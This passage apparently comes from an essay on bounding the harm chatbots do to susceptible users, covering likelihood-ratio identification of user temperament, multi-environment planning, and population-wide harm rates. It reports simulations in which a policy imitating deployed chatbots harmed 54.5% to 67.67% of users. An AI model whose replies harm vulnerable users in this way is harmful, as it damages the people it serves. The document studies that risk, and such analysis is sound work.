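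Ruling out the susceptible candidate may take a long time. If a cue appears in 20% of a steady user's messages and 30% of a susceptible user's, reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of "steady" takes about 180 messages from a steady user, on average. Until then, the steady user gets the replies meant for a susceptible one. Requiring a ratio of only 10 would be quicker, but the chance of wrongly dropping the susceptible candidate could then be as high as 10%.

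The method requires that one of the candidates describe the user correctly throughout. But someone who was steady for 180 messages may become susceptible after a week without sleep, when the assistant has already dropped the candidate that describes a susceptible user. Hu's driving filter showed how serious such a mistake can be.

*Revelations* (2024) mentions a class of problems with a similar structure, multi-environment Markov decision processes, for which algorithms exist even over unlimited horizons. In these problems, the system follows one of several fixed transition rules, and the planner doesn't know which. This is like a user whose temperament is unknown but whose present state is visible. With a chatbot, the user's present state is hidden too.

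### Bounds for a whole population

A provider could stop trying to bound harm to each individual and instead limit the rate of harm across all its users. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned AI systems will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that even a high-confidence assurance still allows rare disasters. A population bound needs no transition model if the provider can measure outcomes directly. Railroads already use fatigue scores in a similar way, to compare schedules across many workers.

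Such a bound depends on who the users are. In the planner's simulations, the policy that imitated deployed chatbots harmed 67.67% of users when the three levels of susceptibility were equally common. The same policy harmed 54.5% when 60% of users had low susceptibility, 30% medium and 10% high. A rate measured among adults who use an assistant for work would be little help in estimating the rate among teenagers who use it for company.

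An average can also hide a badly affected minority. A rate of 0.1% for all users is compatible with a rate of 10% among the most vulnerable 1%. The provider could bound the rate separately for each vulnerable group. As with simulated conversations, however, showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 members of the group with no cases among them. If the group makes up 1% of users and the provider can't identify its members in advance, the provider would have to follow about three million people and assess their condition well enough to recognise harm.
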